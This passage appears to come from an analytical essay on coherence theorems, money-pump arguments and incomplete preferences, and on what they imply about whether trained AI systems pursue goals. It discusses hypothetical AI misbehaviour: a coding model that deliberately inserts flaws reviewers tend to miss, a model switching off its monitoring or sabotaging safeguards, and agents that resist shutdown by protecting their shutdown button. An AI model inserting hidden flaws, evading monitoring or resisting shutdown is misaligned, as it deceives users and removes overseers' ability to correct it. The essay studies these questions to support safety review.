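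Suppose two programs book holidays. One stores a value for each destination, checks the forecast and calculates which to book. The other looks up its answers in a long table copied from the first program last summer. As long as nothing changes, they make the same bookings, and the same utility function describes both. If the coast has a wet year, the first program will start booking the mountains and the second will carry on as before. Levine says only that an agent with such preferences behaves "as if" it were maximizing, and the theorem shows no more than that. Anthropic's claim about dangerous goals, however, is about what causes the model's behaviour, so the difference between the two programs matters.

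The axioms also put no limit on what the agent prefers, and none of them refers to power, resources or survival. A system can satisfy all four whether it ranks being switched off first or last. If the agent could predict every outcome with certainty, lotteries would no longer matter and the theorem would require only a ranking without cycles, which seems too weak a condition to show that a machine will try to take over.

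### Every policy maximizes some utility function

People who make Allais's choices can reasonably say that getting nothing is worse after turning down a certain £1 million than after a gamble that was always likely to fail. If these count as two different outcomes, the contradiction disappears. For example, if £1 million has a utility of 1, £5 million 1.2, ordinary nothing 0, and nothing with regret −2, then the certain £1 million has a higher expected utility than the first gamble (1 against 0.99). The chance of £5 million still has a higher expected utility than the chance of £1 million (0.12 against 0.11).

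The same move works for any other violation. In the extreme case, an outcome is the agent's whole history, meaning everything it observed and did. Every deterministic policy then maximizes some utility function, and the proof is short.

A deterministic policy π prescribes one action for each history so far. Let u(h) = 1 if every action in the history h is the one π prescribes at that point, and u(h) = 0 otherwise. An agent that follows π always gets a utility of 1, whatever chance events occur, so its expected utility is 1. Since u is never greater than 1, π maximizes expected utility, and any policy that has some chance of departing from π has a lower expected utility.

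A common variant gives the agent 1 point for each step at which it does what π prescribes and adds up the points, but following π doesn't always maximize the total. Suppose π walks a robot off a cliff at the third step of a run that could have lasted 100 steps, so the robot collects 3 points. A robot that swerves at the third step and then follows π along a path that leads inland collects 99. The all-or-nothing version avoids this problem because a single departure from π reduces the utility to zero.

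Language models usually sample each token from the probabilities the network outputs. If the random numbers used for sampling count as part of what the model observes, its policy is deterministic and the proof applies unchanged. Otherwise, the utility function can assign 1 to every text the model might produce. Networks normally give every token at least a tiny probability, so every possible text would get a utility of 1. The model still maximizes this function, even though it ranks no text above any other.

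The research agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses a similar construction for a more hopeful purpose. If there are any histories in which an agent behaves as its user intends, then some reward function is maximized only by such behaviour. This function rewards the agent every few steps if its history is one of those histories. As the agenda acknowledges, whether a real reward model could represent such a function, or learn it from a reasonable amount of data, is a separate problem. But the construction means that even a perfectly well-behaved system would be an expected utility maximizer, so proving that a model is one would not tell a safety reviewer whether it was well behaved.

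In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used the triviality result to argue against the view that coherence theorems show that advanced AI will be goal-directed. As Ronny Fernandez summarizes the argument in *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximizing a utility function does not imply being goal-directed. The twitching robot, for example, maximizes a utility function but is not goal-directed. Fernandez calls the argument "technically sound" but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour.

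Defenders of the original argument have also replied that nobody had such utility functions in mind, and that they meant agents that want apples or money, not agents that want to have traded apples in a particular order. They are probably right, but in saying so they concede Shah's main point. The theorem applies equally well to both kinds of agent, so the claim that an AI system will care about things like apples and money needs other support, possibly from facts about training, which often rewards results. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that there is at least some pressure in this direction. Whether there is such pressure is an empirical question, and the proof above doesn't help answer it.

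The triviality result is no reassurance to a developer either, because a ruthless planner with a single fixed aim also maximizes the utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it does. The result removes one argument for expecting a trained AI to have goals, but how likely it is to have them still depends on the other evidence.

### World states and world histories

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo looked for a definition of outcomes that would give the coherence argument some content. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that strong enough optimization should remove any incoherence that a human could easily predict. Ngo first points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern preferences at a single moment, most of them hypothetical, whereas Yudkowsky's claim is about observed behaviour over time. Applying the axioms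 to that behaviour requires specifying what the agent was choosing between at each step.

Ngo considers an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If an outcome is a whole world history, there is nothing wrong with this, because the agent may just like histories that contain round trips. If an outcome is a world state, a snapshot of the world at one instant, the agent is in trouble. Let V(F), V(J) and V(B) be the value in dollars of being in San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley, counting the best the agent could do from there. It paid to leave each city when it could have stayed, so

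V(J) − 50 > V(F),  V(B) − 50 > V(J),  V(F) − 50 > V(B).

Adding the three inequalities gives −150 > 0, so no such values exist. With utility restricted to states, the theorem again rules something out.

But Ngo knows of no coherence theorem that requires the restriction, and it excludes too much. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. The state of the world in any single year doesn't contain enough information to settle whether this has happened, since records can be lost or forged. Shah's example is a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that the rest had come before it. People who care how they bring something about, as well as what results, also care about histories. An AI service that its designers had limited to a fixed amount of time and resources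 would too.

The restriction is also too weak in another respect, because nobody ever returns to exactly the same state. The traveller who gets back to San Francisco is older and remembers the trip. If those details count as part of the state, the traveller has not gone round in a circle. People usually ignore such differences, so someone who turns down an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later seems inconsistent. But the second offer is, strictly, of an ice cream plus the memory of having refused one, and no axiom forbids an agent to care a great deal about that memory.

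Ngo concludes that the argument works only if we sort outcomes by the features humans consider important, and that we would do better to stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour. Ngo later added a note doubting whether the two definitions were useful, but stood by the general point.

This conclusion seems slightly too pessimistic. A reviewer could choose a few features, such as which credentials a model holds and whether its monitoring is switched on, and propose that the model is indifferent between situations that agree on all of them. The theorem would then rule out plenty of behavior. If the model repeatedly went to some trouble to switch the monitoring off and then on again, with nothing else changing, the proposal would be wrong. But the proposal is a hypothesis about one model, and the reviewer needs evidence for it, which calling the model coherent does not provide.

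### One reward for each step

Reinforcement learning has its own standard restriction, which is that the reward for a step can't depend on how the agent got there. Researchers usually represent the environment as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on that state and action. A Markov reward function assigns each step a number that also depends only on the state and action. The agent's score is the sum of these numbers, usually with a discount for later ones.

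In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks a designer can express with a Markov reward function. They considered three forms of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies from better to worse, and a partial ordering of trajectories. For each form, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward function can capture.

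One of their examples has the structure of "exclusive or". In a simple version, an agent walks through two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. The task is to press each colour once, so red-blue and blue-red are acceptable and the other two policies are not. For red-blue to score more than red-red, blue must give more reward than red in the second room. For blue-red to score more than blue-blue, red must give more reward than blue in that room. No reward function can do both, because the reward in the second room can't depend on which button the agent pressed in the first.

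Another example is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the agent's position. If always going left and always going up are both optimal, so is a path that mixes the two. Adding the previous move to the state would solve this, because the reward could then penalize turning. So, as with Ngo's traveller, how much the restriction excludes depends on how much information the state includes.

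Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all the conditions they tried, no reward function could express some of the sets. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also gave an algorithm that efficiently finds a suitable reward function if one exists and reports when none does.

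Observing a model can rarely show that it maximizes no Markov reward, so calling it a "reward maximizer" rules out little. If a policy chooses its action from the current state alone, we can set the reward to 1 for the action it takes in each state and 0 for all others. The policy then earns the maximum reward at every step, so it is optimal unless actions can end the run early, as at the cliff. Abel and colleagues give an example in which a set containing just one policy is inexpressible, but only because a rival policy differs from it solely in a state that neither ever reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes the same observation about this example. The interesting failures concern sets and orderings of policies, which a designer can use to specify what is wanted, whereas a trained model is a single policy.

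The restriction does constrain an agent that acts differently on two visits to the same state, since this can be optimal only if both actions are equally good there. For a language model, though, the natural choice of state is the text so far, which never repeats within a conversation because it keeps growing. A reward for each token given the text so far is in effect a utility function over histories, and every policy maximizes some such function.

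The restriction also no longer rules out much if the reward at each step can be several numbers instead of one. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), for any set of deterministic policies, there is then a reward that characterizes it.

A more promising way to rule something out is to require one reward function to fit many environments. Abel and colleagues proved that even when a task can be expressed by a reward function in each of several environments, there may be no single reward function that expresses it in all of them. This requirement is closer to what a reviewer means by a stable goal. If a model handles customer emails, software and spreadsheets, a separate reward function for each only records what the model does. A single short one that fits all three would be informative, because there might easily have been none. Xu and Rivera (2024), in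 *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, take a related approach by favouring policies that are nearly optimal for sparse rewards, which attach to only a few states or transitions.

### Why behaviour does not fix the goal

Perhaps a system's real goal is whatever utility function gives the simplest account of its behaviour. That would favour "wants the cheese", which is short, over the function that gives 1 to whatever a policy does, which is as complicated as the policy.

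Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a result that counts against this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They studied how an AI system could learn what humans want by watching them, but the mathematics applies to any agent. People make mistakes, so their behaviour depends both on what they want and on how they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann call the second part a planner, a function p that turns a reward function R into a policy. The pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

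Even an ideal observer who knows the whole policy π and the environment can't infer the reward function from them alone. Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π. More tests wouldn't help, because the observer already knows what π does in every situation.

Suppose a model writes good code but now and then leaves in a security flaw. Several pairs account for exactly the same code:

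| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| Secure code | Competent, but overlooks some flaws |
| Insecure code | Competent, and inserts only flaws that reviewers tend to miss |
| Insecure code | Perverse: does what the first planner would do for the opposite goal |
| None | Fixed: produces this behaviour whatever the goal |
| Writing precisely what it writes | Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

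Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simplicity doesn't rule out the last three rows, though most people would dismiss them as silly. They measured the complexity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. Suppose the shortest program for the model's policy is a million bits long. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy and takes only a short extra instruction, so the program for a compatible pair can't be much shorter than a million bits. The pair with no goal, whose planner ignores the reward and follows the policy, adds only a short instruction to the policy's program, so it is about as simple as any compatible pair can be. The same reasoning applies to the greedy planner.

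For any planner p, the perverse planner −p flips the sign of the reward function it is given and then does what p would do. If p produces the policy π when given R, then −p produces π when given −R. Flipping two signs takes very little code, so the pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) are almost equally complex, and we can't use simplicity to determine whether the goal is R or −R.

These results depend on the programming language used to measure length. An eccentric language could make the sensible answer one character long, so Armstrong and Mindermann make the mild assumption that operations like flipping a sign are short in the chosen language. They also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the silly ones, though their case for this is weaker and the result about opposite goals doesn't depend on it. They argue that a realistic account of human planning has to contain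 many details about human error, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about which behaviour is rational, and give Allais's choices as an example. The conjecture is plausible for humans, but nobody has shown that it holds for a trained model, whose errors might be simpler or just complicated in a different way.

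Another complication, besides mistakes in planning, is that one behaviour is consistent with many combinations of a goal and a model of the world, as Levine points out. In Levine's example of a false belief, a delivery drone puts a pizza down in traffic because its map marks the highway as the customer's address. An observer who saw only the landing might think the drone had a correct map and was trying to cause a crash.

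A reviewer who knew a model's entire policy could predict everything it would do without knowing its goal. But no reviewer knows the entire policy of a language model, and developers keep changing their models, so ambiguity about the goal matters. In the case of the coding model, the two hypotheses fit all the code it writes today but predict different things about its successor. If the model wants secure code but overlooks flaws, making it more capable should make its code safer. If it wants insecure code and plans well, making it more capable should make the flaws harder to find.

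People can usually work out what others want well enough. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by saying that humans share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, which they can't have learned from observation alone. A reviewer can make similar assumptions, for example that the coding model is about as good at noticing flaws in its own code as in other people's. She could then give the model its own work under someone else's name and ask for a review. If it finds the flaw at once, it is less likely to have overlooked the flaw when writing the code. The test is sensible, but its result depends on the assumption. The model may find reviewing code easier than writing it, and a model that wanted the flaw to survive would have a reason not to find it.

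## Money-pump arguments and the dispute over complete preferences

The case for expecting a capable system to satisfy the axioms rests on money-pump arguments. These work fairly well against circular preferences but are much weaker against incomplete preferences, which no single utility function can describe.

### The pump against circular preferences

Consider again the agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. Suppose it starts with an apple and 100 cents, and will pay a cent each time to swap its fruit for one it prefers.

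| Offer | Fruit after accepting | Cents left |
|---|---|---|
| A quince for the apple and one cent | Quince | 99 |
| A pear for the quince and one cent | Pear | 98 |
| An apple for the pear and one cent | Apple | 97 |

It now holds an apple again and is three cents poorer. After 33 rounds it has one cent left.

This requires several assumptions:

- The agent cares about money, and each of its preferences is worth more than a cent to it.
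- Its preferences don't change, and it values an apple after three swaps exactly as it valued the first one.
- Somebody is able to make these offers in this order.
- The agent considers each offer by itself, without asking what comes next.

The last assumption fits a capable system poorly. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book-length defence of such arguments, the philosopher Gustafsson requires the agent to know every offer in advance, because losing to someone better informed need not show that anything is wrong with the agent's preferences.

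With that knowledge, the agent can reason backwards. If it reaches the third offer holding a pear, it will accept. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending up with an apple and 97 cents, while declining means keeping a quince and 99 cents. It prefers the quince, so it declines the second offer. It has paid one cent for a fruit it likes better than the one it started with, so by its own preferences it is no worse off.

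Gustafsson gets round this by changing the offers. The agent again holds an apple and knows what is coming, but now the first offer it accepts is the last:

1. Pay one cent and keep the apple.
2. Swap the apple for a pear, free of charge.
3. Swap the apple for a quince, free of charge.

At the third offer, the agent would take the quince. So at the second, it would in effect be choosing between a pear and a quince, and would take the pear. At the first, it is choosing between a pear and an apple that costs a cent, and it pays because it prefers the apple by more than a cent. It knew from the start that it could keep both the apple and the cent by refusing every offer. In a longer version, the agent pays more than a million dollars.

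This version still depends on what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. An agent that resolved in advance to refuse all three offers, and did so, would not lose the cent. Gustafsson argues that avoiding the loss this way has problems of its own. Those problems matter less for predicting an AI system, since a program can follow a fixed plan whether or not doing so is rational. But to carry out this plan, the program has to turn down a swap it prefers, which would give an observer some reason to doubt that its preferences are really circular.

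### The pump against incomplete preferences

An agent that prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them, or it may have what the philosopher Elliott Thornley calls a preferential gap. Completeness allows indifference but rules out preferential gaps. Thornley illustrates the difference by comparing a choice between two pots of ten dollars with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to one of the pots makes the agent prefer it, so the agent was indifferent. Adding a dollar to the egg may not make the agent prefer the egg, in which case the agent has a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap will still end up with one of the options if it has to choose, so the fact that it chooses doesn't show that its preferences are complete.

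Let A be the egg with a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus and has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A, and someone offers to swap A for B and then B for A-minus. Neither swap goes against its preferences, so it may accept both. It then has only the egg, when it could have kept the dollar too.

The agent may accept both swaps, but its preferences don't require it to, whereas the agent with circular preferences had to pay, given those preferences and Gustafsson's principle. The first agent could keep the egg and the dollar, or swap once and keep the album, without acting against any preference. Separability makes the loss permissible, because if the dollar it gave up no longer counts, A-minus is as acceptable as B at the second offer.

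### Why the other axioms depend on completeness

Completeness is only one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but Gustafsson's arguments for the other three assume it. For example, suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z but doesn't prefer X to Z. If its preferences are complete, it must either prefer Z to X, which makes its preferences cyclic, or be indifferent between them, and a money pump can exploit either pattern. If its preferences can be incomplete, it might instead have a gap between X and Z, meaning that it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent.

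An exploiter could try to use the gap by offering a choice between X and Z, hoping the agent takes Z, and then charging it a cent to upgrade to Y and another cent to upgrade from Y to X. But an agent that foresees the upgrades knows that taking Z would leave it with X and two cents less, which is worse than X alone, so it takes X at the start.

The money-pump argument for independence also relies on completeness. An agent might prefer one lottery to another, but not prefer the first once the same third possibility is mixed into both. If its preferences are complete, it must then be indifferent between the two mixtures or prefer the second, and an exploiter can use either. If it instead has a preference gap, meaning it neither prefers one mixture nor is indifferent between them, it is much harder to exploit.

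Even when preferences are complete, a money pump for independence has to be constructed carefully. Arbital describes one against people who make the choices in the Allais paradox. A coin toss decides whether the player gets nothing or a prize, and a switch sets the prize to either $1 million for certain or a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. Before the toss, the player can have a 50 per cent chance of $1 million or a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, and pays a cent to set the switch to the larger sum. If the player wins the toss, the other setting now offers $1 million for certain, so the player pays another cent to switch back. As with the fruit, a player who foresaw the second payment would not make the first. Gustafsson still thinks there are compelling money pumps for independence.

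Nobody has a true money pump against agents that violate continuity. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023), drawing on Gustafsson, gives the closest argument. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent chance of some outcome, and still pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-million or one-in-a-trillion chance of it. These choices are strange, but they don't guarantee a loss.

Incomplete preferences can still have a good deal of structure. According to Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences*, if we drop completeness from one standard list of axioms, we can represent the agent by a convex set of expected utilities instead of a single one. Roughly, the agent prefers one option to another when every function in the set ranks it higher. Some functions might rank the egg above the album and others the reverse, while all of them favour an extra dollar.

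### Thornley's objection and his rule

In 2023, Thornley argued that AI safety writers had been citing nonexistent theorems for years. He defined a coherence theorem as one stating that an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. None of the results that writers usually cite is a coherence theorem in this sense.

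| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms maximize expected utility | Any mention of dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Beliefs that break the rules of probability allow a set of bets that is sure to lose | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Any constraint on preferences |
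| Wald's complete class theorem | Undominated policies maximize expected utility for some probabilities | A reason to have complete preferences |

Dutch book arguments show how an agent can lose by its own standards. In an example from Arbital, someone thinks a coin has a 60 per cent chance of heads and a 70 per cent chance of tails. They would trade an apple for 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails, because they value that offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, but they get only 0.8 apples however the coin lands. The mistake is in their beliefs, though, and correcting it would not close any gap in their preferences between the egg and the album.

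Money-pump arguments might still supply what the theorems leave out, but Thornley proposed that an agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself from money pumps by never choosing an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. For example, an agent that swaps an egg and a dollar for an album will not then swap the album for the egg alone, because it considers the egg alone worse than the egg and dollar it turned down.

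Thornley also argued that the rule never makes the agent act against a preference, provided its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers. Suppose it has turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The rule excludes B because B is worse than A. This makes the agent act against a preference only if it prefers B to C. But then C is also worse than A, and an agent that foresaw being left with two worse options would have kept A.

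An agent with circular preferences could also avoid its losses by remembering what it had turned down, but it would have to refuse something it prefers. An agent with a preferential gap would not, because it uses the rule only to settle choices that its preferences leave open. This way of avoiding losses is therefore much more plausible for incomplete preferences than for circular ones.

Taken literally, the rule can forbid every available option when chance is involved. Suppose an agent turns down £5 for a ticket that might win £20. The ticket loses, and the organisers offer a consolation prize of £1 or £2. The rule forbids both because they are worse than the £5. The agent should instead compare the plans it had before the draw.

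### What Petersen proved

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, states a version of the rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, in terms of plans, which specify what the agent will do in every contingency. At each choice, the agent discards any plan that is worse than another it could still follow, along with any plan it values exactly as much as a discarded one. If several remain, it also discards those that were worse than another plan at an earlier stage. It can then pick any plan that is left.

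In the egg example, the agent starts with three plans, which lead to A (the egg and the dollar), B (the album) and A-minus (the egg alone). It never follows the plan that leads to A-minus, because that plan is worse than the one that leads to A. It may follow either of the other two.

Petersen assumes only that no cycle in the agent's preferences contains a strict preference. He proved that such an agent never ends up with an option worse than another it could have had, if it knows what it will be offered. This also holds under uncertainty for an agent that makes a fresh plan at each step, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. It holds without that condition for an agent that reasons backwards from later choices. So an agent can avoid dominated plans even if its preferences are incomplete.

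How agents with preferential gaps should handle uncertainty is still disputed. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which the album, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. However the coin landed, the agent has no preference between the boxes' contents, which are either the egg and a dollar against the album, or the album and a dollar against the egg. Under a principle called Statewise Maximality, it may therefore take the right box. But the left box offers the same chances of getting the egg or the album, each with a dollar added, so a rival principle, Stochastic Dominance, requires the agent to prefer it. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend the second principle in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. If they are right, an agent with a preferential gap between the egg and the album can't always choose freely between gambles over them. It can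 still have the gap, because preferring the left box doesn't involve ranking the egg against the album.

A more serious worry is that an agent following Petersen's rule might gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Once it has given up A for B, it reliably refuses A-minus, which looks like a preference for B. Petersen calls this trammelling. He argues that it doesn't occur when the agent knows the structure of its choices, because every plan that was acceptable at the start remained open until the agent chose. He also proved that when the agent discovers choices it hadn't thought of, trammelling can occur only if those choices bring new outcomes, and that even then some of the agent's choices remain arbitrary. His argument about known choices is conceptual and not a theorem, and he didn't work out the cases that combine unforeseen choices with chance events.

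John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, replied that the rule merely moves the trammelling to the beginning. The agent somehow picks one of the acceptable plans, and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Petersen answers that this confuses what the agent did with what it had to do. A mule that can't compare hay with water becomes predictable once it starts walking towards the hay, but it might walk towards the water if it were put back at the start.

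Both are right about the mule, but they are interested in different things. Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to build agents that don't resist being switched off. An agent with complete preferences will usually have some preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed, and so a reason to interfere with the button. Thornley therefore proposes giving the agent preferential gaps between futures that differ in when it shuts down. Wentworth worries that such an agent might settle on a plan in which the button stays unpressed and then protect that plan from its operators. Petersen points out that the proposal places further requirements on the agent to prevent this. A reviewer would need to check those requirements too, because a gap that exists only before the agent commits to a plan gives little assurance about its behavior after deployment.

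### Whether the theorems deserve the name

Many of Thornley's critics objected to the claim that there are no coherence theorems. They said that the cited theorems are real and clearly concern a kind of coherence. Under Arbital's looser definition, a coherence theorem shows that if an agent avoids some particular way of defeating its own purposes, we can view it as having some matching kind of consistency. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem might qualify on a generous reading. Some critics added that hardly anyone had claimed that every advanced AI would maximize expected utility in all situations.

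Thornley replied that people can use the name "coherence theorem" as they like, but that no such theorems exist under a strict definition, and under a loose one they don't support the conclusion that an agent must maximize expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy. The wording of his claim annoyed people, but he seems to be right, since none of the theorems in the table derives completeness from avoiding losses.

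Other critics thought completeness was a reasonable assumption and asked for an example of a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences. Humans are one candidate. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes tool-like AI systems whose preferences are only locally coherent. For example, a translation program has to rank translations of the same sentence, but it doesn't need to compare a good translation of a poem with a good translation of a contract.

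One reply is that for any capable agent with gaps in its preferences, we could construct an equally capable agent without gaps, which would often be simpler. This is plausible, but it does not show that training will produce the agent without gaps.

### The incentive to complete one's preferences

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them, even if it can't be forced into a loss. Wentworth had earlier seen nothing wrong with such preferences, but changed his mind after a colleague's counterargument.

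Their example is a pair of friends, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it for another only when both want to. David's utilities are 1 for mushroom, 2 for pepperoni and 3 for anchovy. John's are 2 for mushroom, 3 for pepperoni and 1 for anchovy. As a pair they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have no joint preference between anchovy and either of the others.

In a simplified version, John and David start with mushroom or anchovy, each with probability one half. They then get a single offer, which is anchovy with probability one quarter and pepperoni otherwise. If either can veto a swap, they will trade mushroom for pepperoni and refuse everything else. Suppose instead that they sign a contract in which John promises never to veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises never to veto one from anchovy to pepperoni. John gains from this, but David loses, because too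 much anchovy turns into pepperoni. They can fix this by drawing lots when they sign, so that David's promise takes effect with probability only one third.

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetoes | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% | 2.375 | 1.875 |
| Full contract | 0% | 75% | 25% | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Contract with lots | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 2 |

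If the friends draw lots, the chance of anchovy stays the same and the whole chance of mushroom goes to pepperoni instead, so both friends are better off. Whatever the result of the draw, a single utility function can then describe the pair's swaps. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same method works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. They conclude that such an agent has an incentive to commit to more complete preferences or to modify itself to have them.

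They present this as a sketch and acknowledge its weak points. The friends ignore the future when they consider a swap but think ahead when they sign the contract. If the two friends expected different offers, there might be no probability that suited both. The method also depends on the right swaps being available. If two castaways each want the only seat in a rescue boat, whoever is left behind can't trade places later, and there may be no contract both would sign.

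Thornley objected that the friends lose out because of their veto rule, not the gaps in their preferences. If they knew that an offer of pepperoni would follow, they could accept anchovy to reach it, so they would need neither a contract nor a change in their preferences. If they didn't know, they would never find out what they had missed and so would have no reason to change.

There is a third possibility, in which the agent itself is short-sighted but something that shapes its preferences is not. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this could be a designer, evolution or the training procedure. Thornley accepts that it could happen, but points out that it is a different argument from the traditional one, in which the agent notices its own losses and corrects itself. He also showed that completing an agent's preferences doesn't always help. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one,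 choosing A means missing an improved A, and in the other, choosing B means missing an improved B. If the agent picks A with probability p, its chance of missing out is

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. Removing the gap reduces that chance only if one situation is more common than the other. For a language model, then, the argument depends on which situations came up in training and whether losses in them changed the model.

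### Wald's complete class theorem

A result by the statistician Abraham Wald comes closest to a theorem that derives expected utility from avoiding domination. Arbital calls Wald's result "the real argument" for weighting utilities by probabilities. Suppose a farmer has to decide what to do with a crop before a night that may bring frost.

| Policy | Payoff on a mild night | Payoff in a frost |
|---|---|---|
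| Leave the crop uncovered | 10 | 0 |
| Cover all of it | 6 | 6 |
| Cover some of it | 7 | 2 |
| Toss a coin between the first two | 8 | 3 |

Covering some of the crop is dominated, because tossing a coin does better on average whatever the weather. It is also the only policy that doesn't maximize expected payoff for any probability of frost. It beats full cover only if the chance of frost is below 20 per cent, and beats no cover only if the chance is above 60 per cent. Leaving the crop uncovered is best below 40 per cent, covering all of it is best above 40 per cent, and the coin toss ties with both at exactly 40 per cent.

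Wald proved that this holds in general. With finitely many states, observations and actions, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every state a nonzero chance. The policy can depend on evidence such as a weather forecast, since it still has one average payoff for each state. We can see why the theorem is true by plotting each policy as a point, with its payoff on a mild night along one axis and its payoff in a frost along the other. Mixing policies at random fills in the space between the points. Through any undominated point, we can draw a straight line with every other policy on or below it, and the slope of the line gives the probabilities.

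Unlike a representation theorem, Wald's theorem starts from the avoidance of losses, but it takes the payoffs as given. The farmer must already be able to put every outcome on a single scale, which requires complete and transitive preferences over outcomes. As in Savage's theorem, the scale must also be the same in every state. Wald's theorem therefore shows how an agent with a utility function should deal with uncertainty, but it gives an agent without one no reason to acquire one.

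The same geometry applies to the dispute over trammelling, with an agent's several utility functions on the axes in place of the two kinds of weather. If the agent can mix its plans at random, any undominated plan maximizes some weighted average of those functions. An observer of a single run can therefore describe the agent as maximizing one utility function, much as Wentworth says. But in the next run the agent may choose a plan that fits different weights, so a reviewer who inferred a stable goal from the first run could be wrong about the second.

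### What it costs to avoid exploitation

Bales is less sceptical than Thornley about the money pump for completeness and suspects it succeeds if the aim is only to model an AI system's behaviour. He objects mainly to the next step in the argument, from the claim that inconsistent agents are exploitable to the claim that advanced AI systems will not be exploitable.

Successful organisations are often exploitable in this sense. For example, a company's three-member board that votes by majority can have circular preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent, because two members may prefer X to Y, two may prefer Y to Z, and two may prefer Z to X. Companies face strong competition, yet many keep majority voting, presumably because circular preferences rarely do them much harm or because voting has other advantages.

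Bales argues that the benefits of being immune to money pumps are smaller than they look. A pump does harm only if somebody operates it, and that person has to know the system's preferences, want to take advantage of them and control the goods. Immunity also gives only limited protection, because exploitation in ordinary life hardly ever involves circular preferences. Fraudsters lie, skilled investors profit from knowing more, and states make threats. These methods work just as well against a perfect maximizer of expected utility.

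Immunity also has drawbacks. Developers could instead put the effort it requires into making the system better at something else, such as understanding financial markets. If a system describes the world in fine detail, choosing consistently across all its options takes more computation than is feasible, and even a close approximation takes a lot. A third drawback is that an AI system training its own successor may need to give it different preferences. Suppose the first system has the circular preferences about fruit, including a preference for quinces over apples. A consistent successor must lack at least one of these preferences, and it might prefer apples to quinces. It would then pay to swap quinces for apples, an outcome that is worse by the first system's preferences.

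Bales thinks it plausible that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation would outweigh its benefits, but he gives no figures, and the balance could change. For instance, he mentions that an adversary who obtained a system's source code might find the system easier to exploit. He accepts the weaker claim that the threat of exploitation will push AI systems towards approximating consistent agents, mostly in situations they are likely to meet and especially where someone might exploit them. A chance to disable monitoring or sabotage a safeguard will usually be rare, and nobody in that situation is trying to money-pump the system. So the pressure towards consistency may be weakest in the situations that a safety case most needs to cover.

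## Whether training removes exploitable preferences

Money-pump arguments show at most that certain preferences can lead an agent into losses by its own standards. To conclude that a particular model doesn't have those preferences, we also need some process that removed them in response to such losses. The obvious candidate for a language model is its training, but training responds to reward, and a loss by the model's own standards may never affect the reward.

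### Grace's argument for a force towards coherence

Grace gives two replies to Shah's objection that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. First, coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, as long as it makes some behaviours more likely than others. Second, a system can look coherent to an observer and still be in conflict inside. In Grace's example, two couples sit in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

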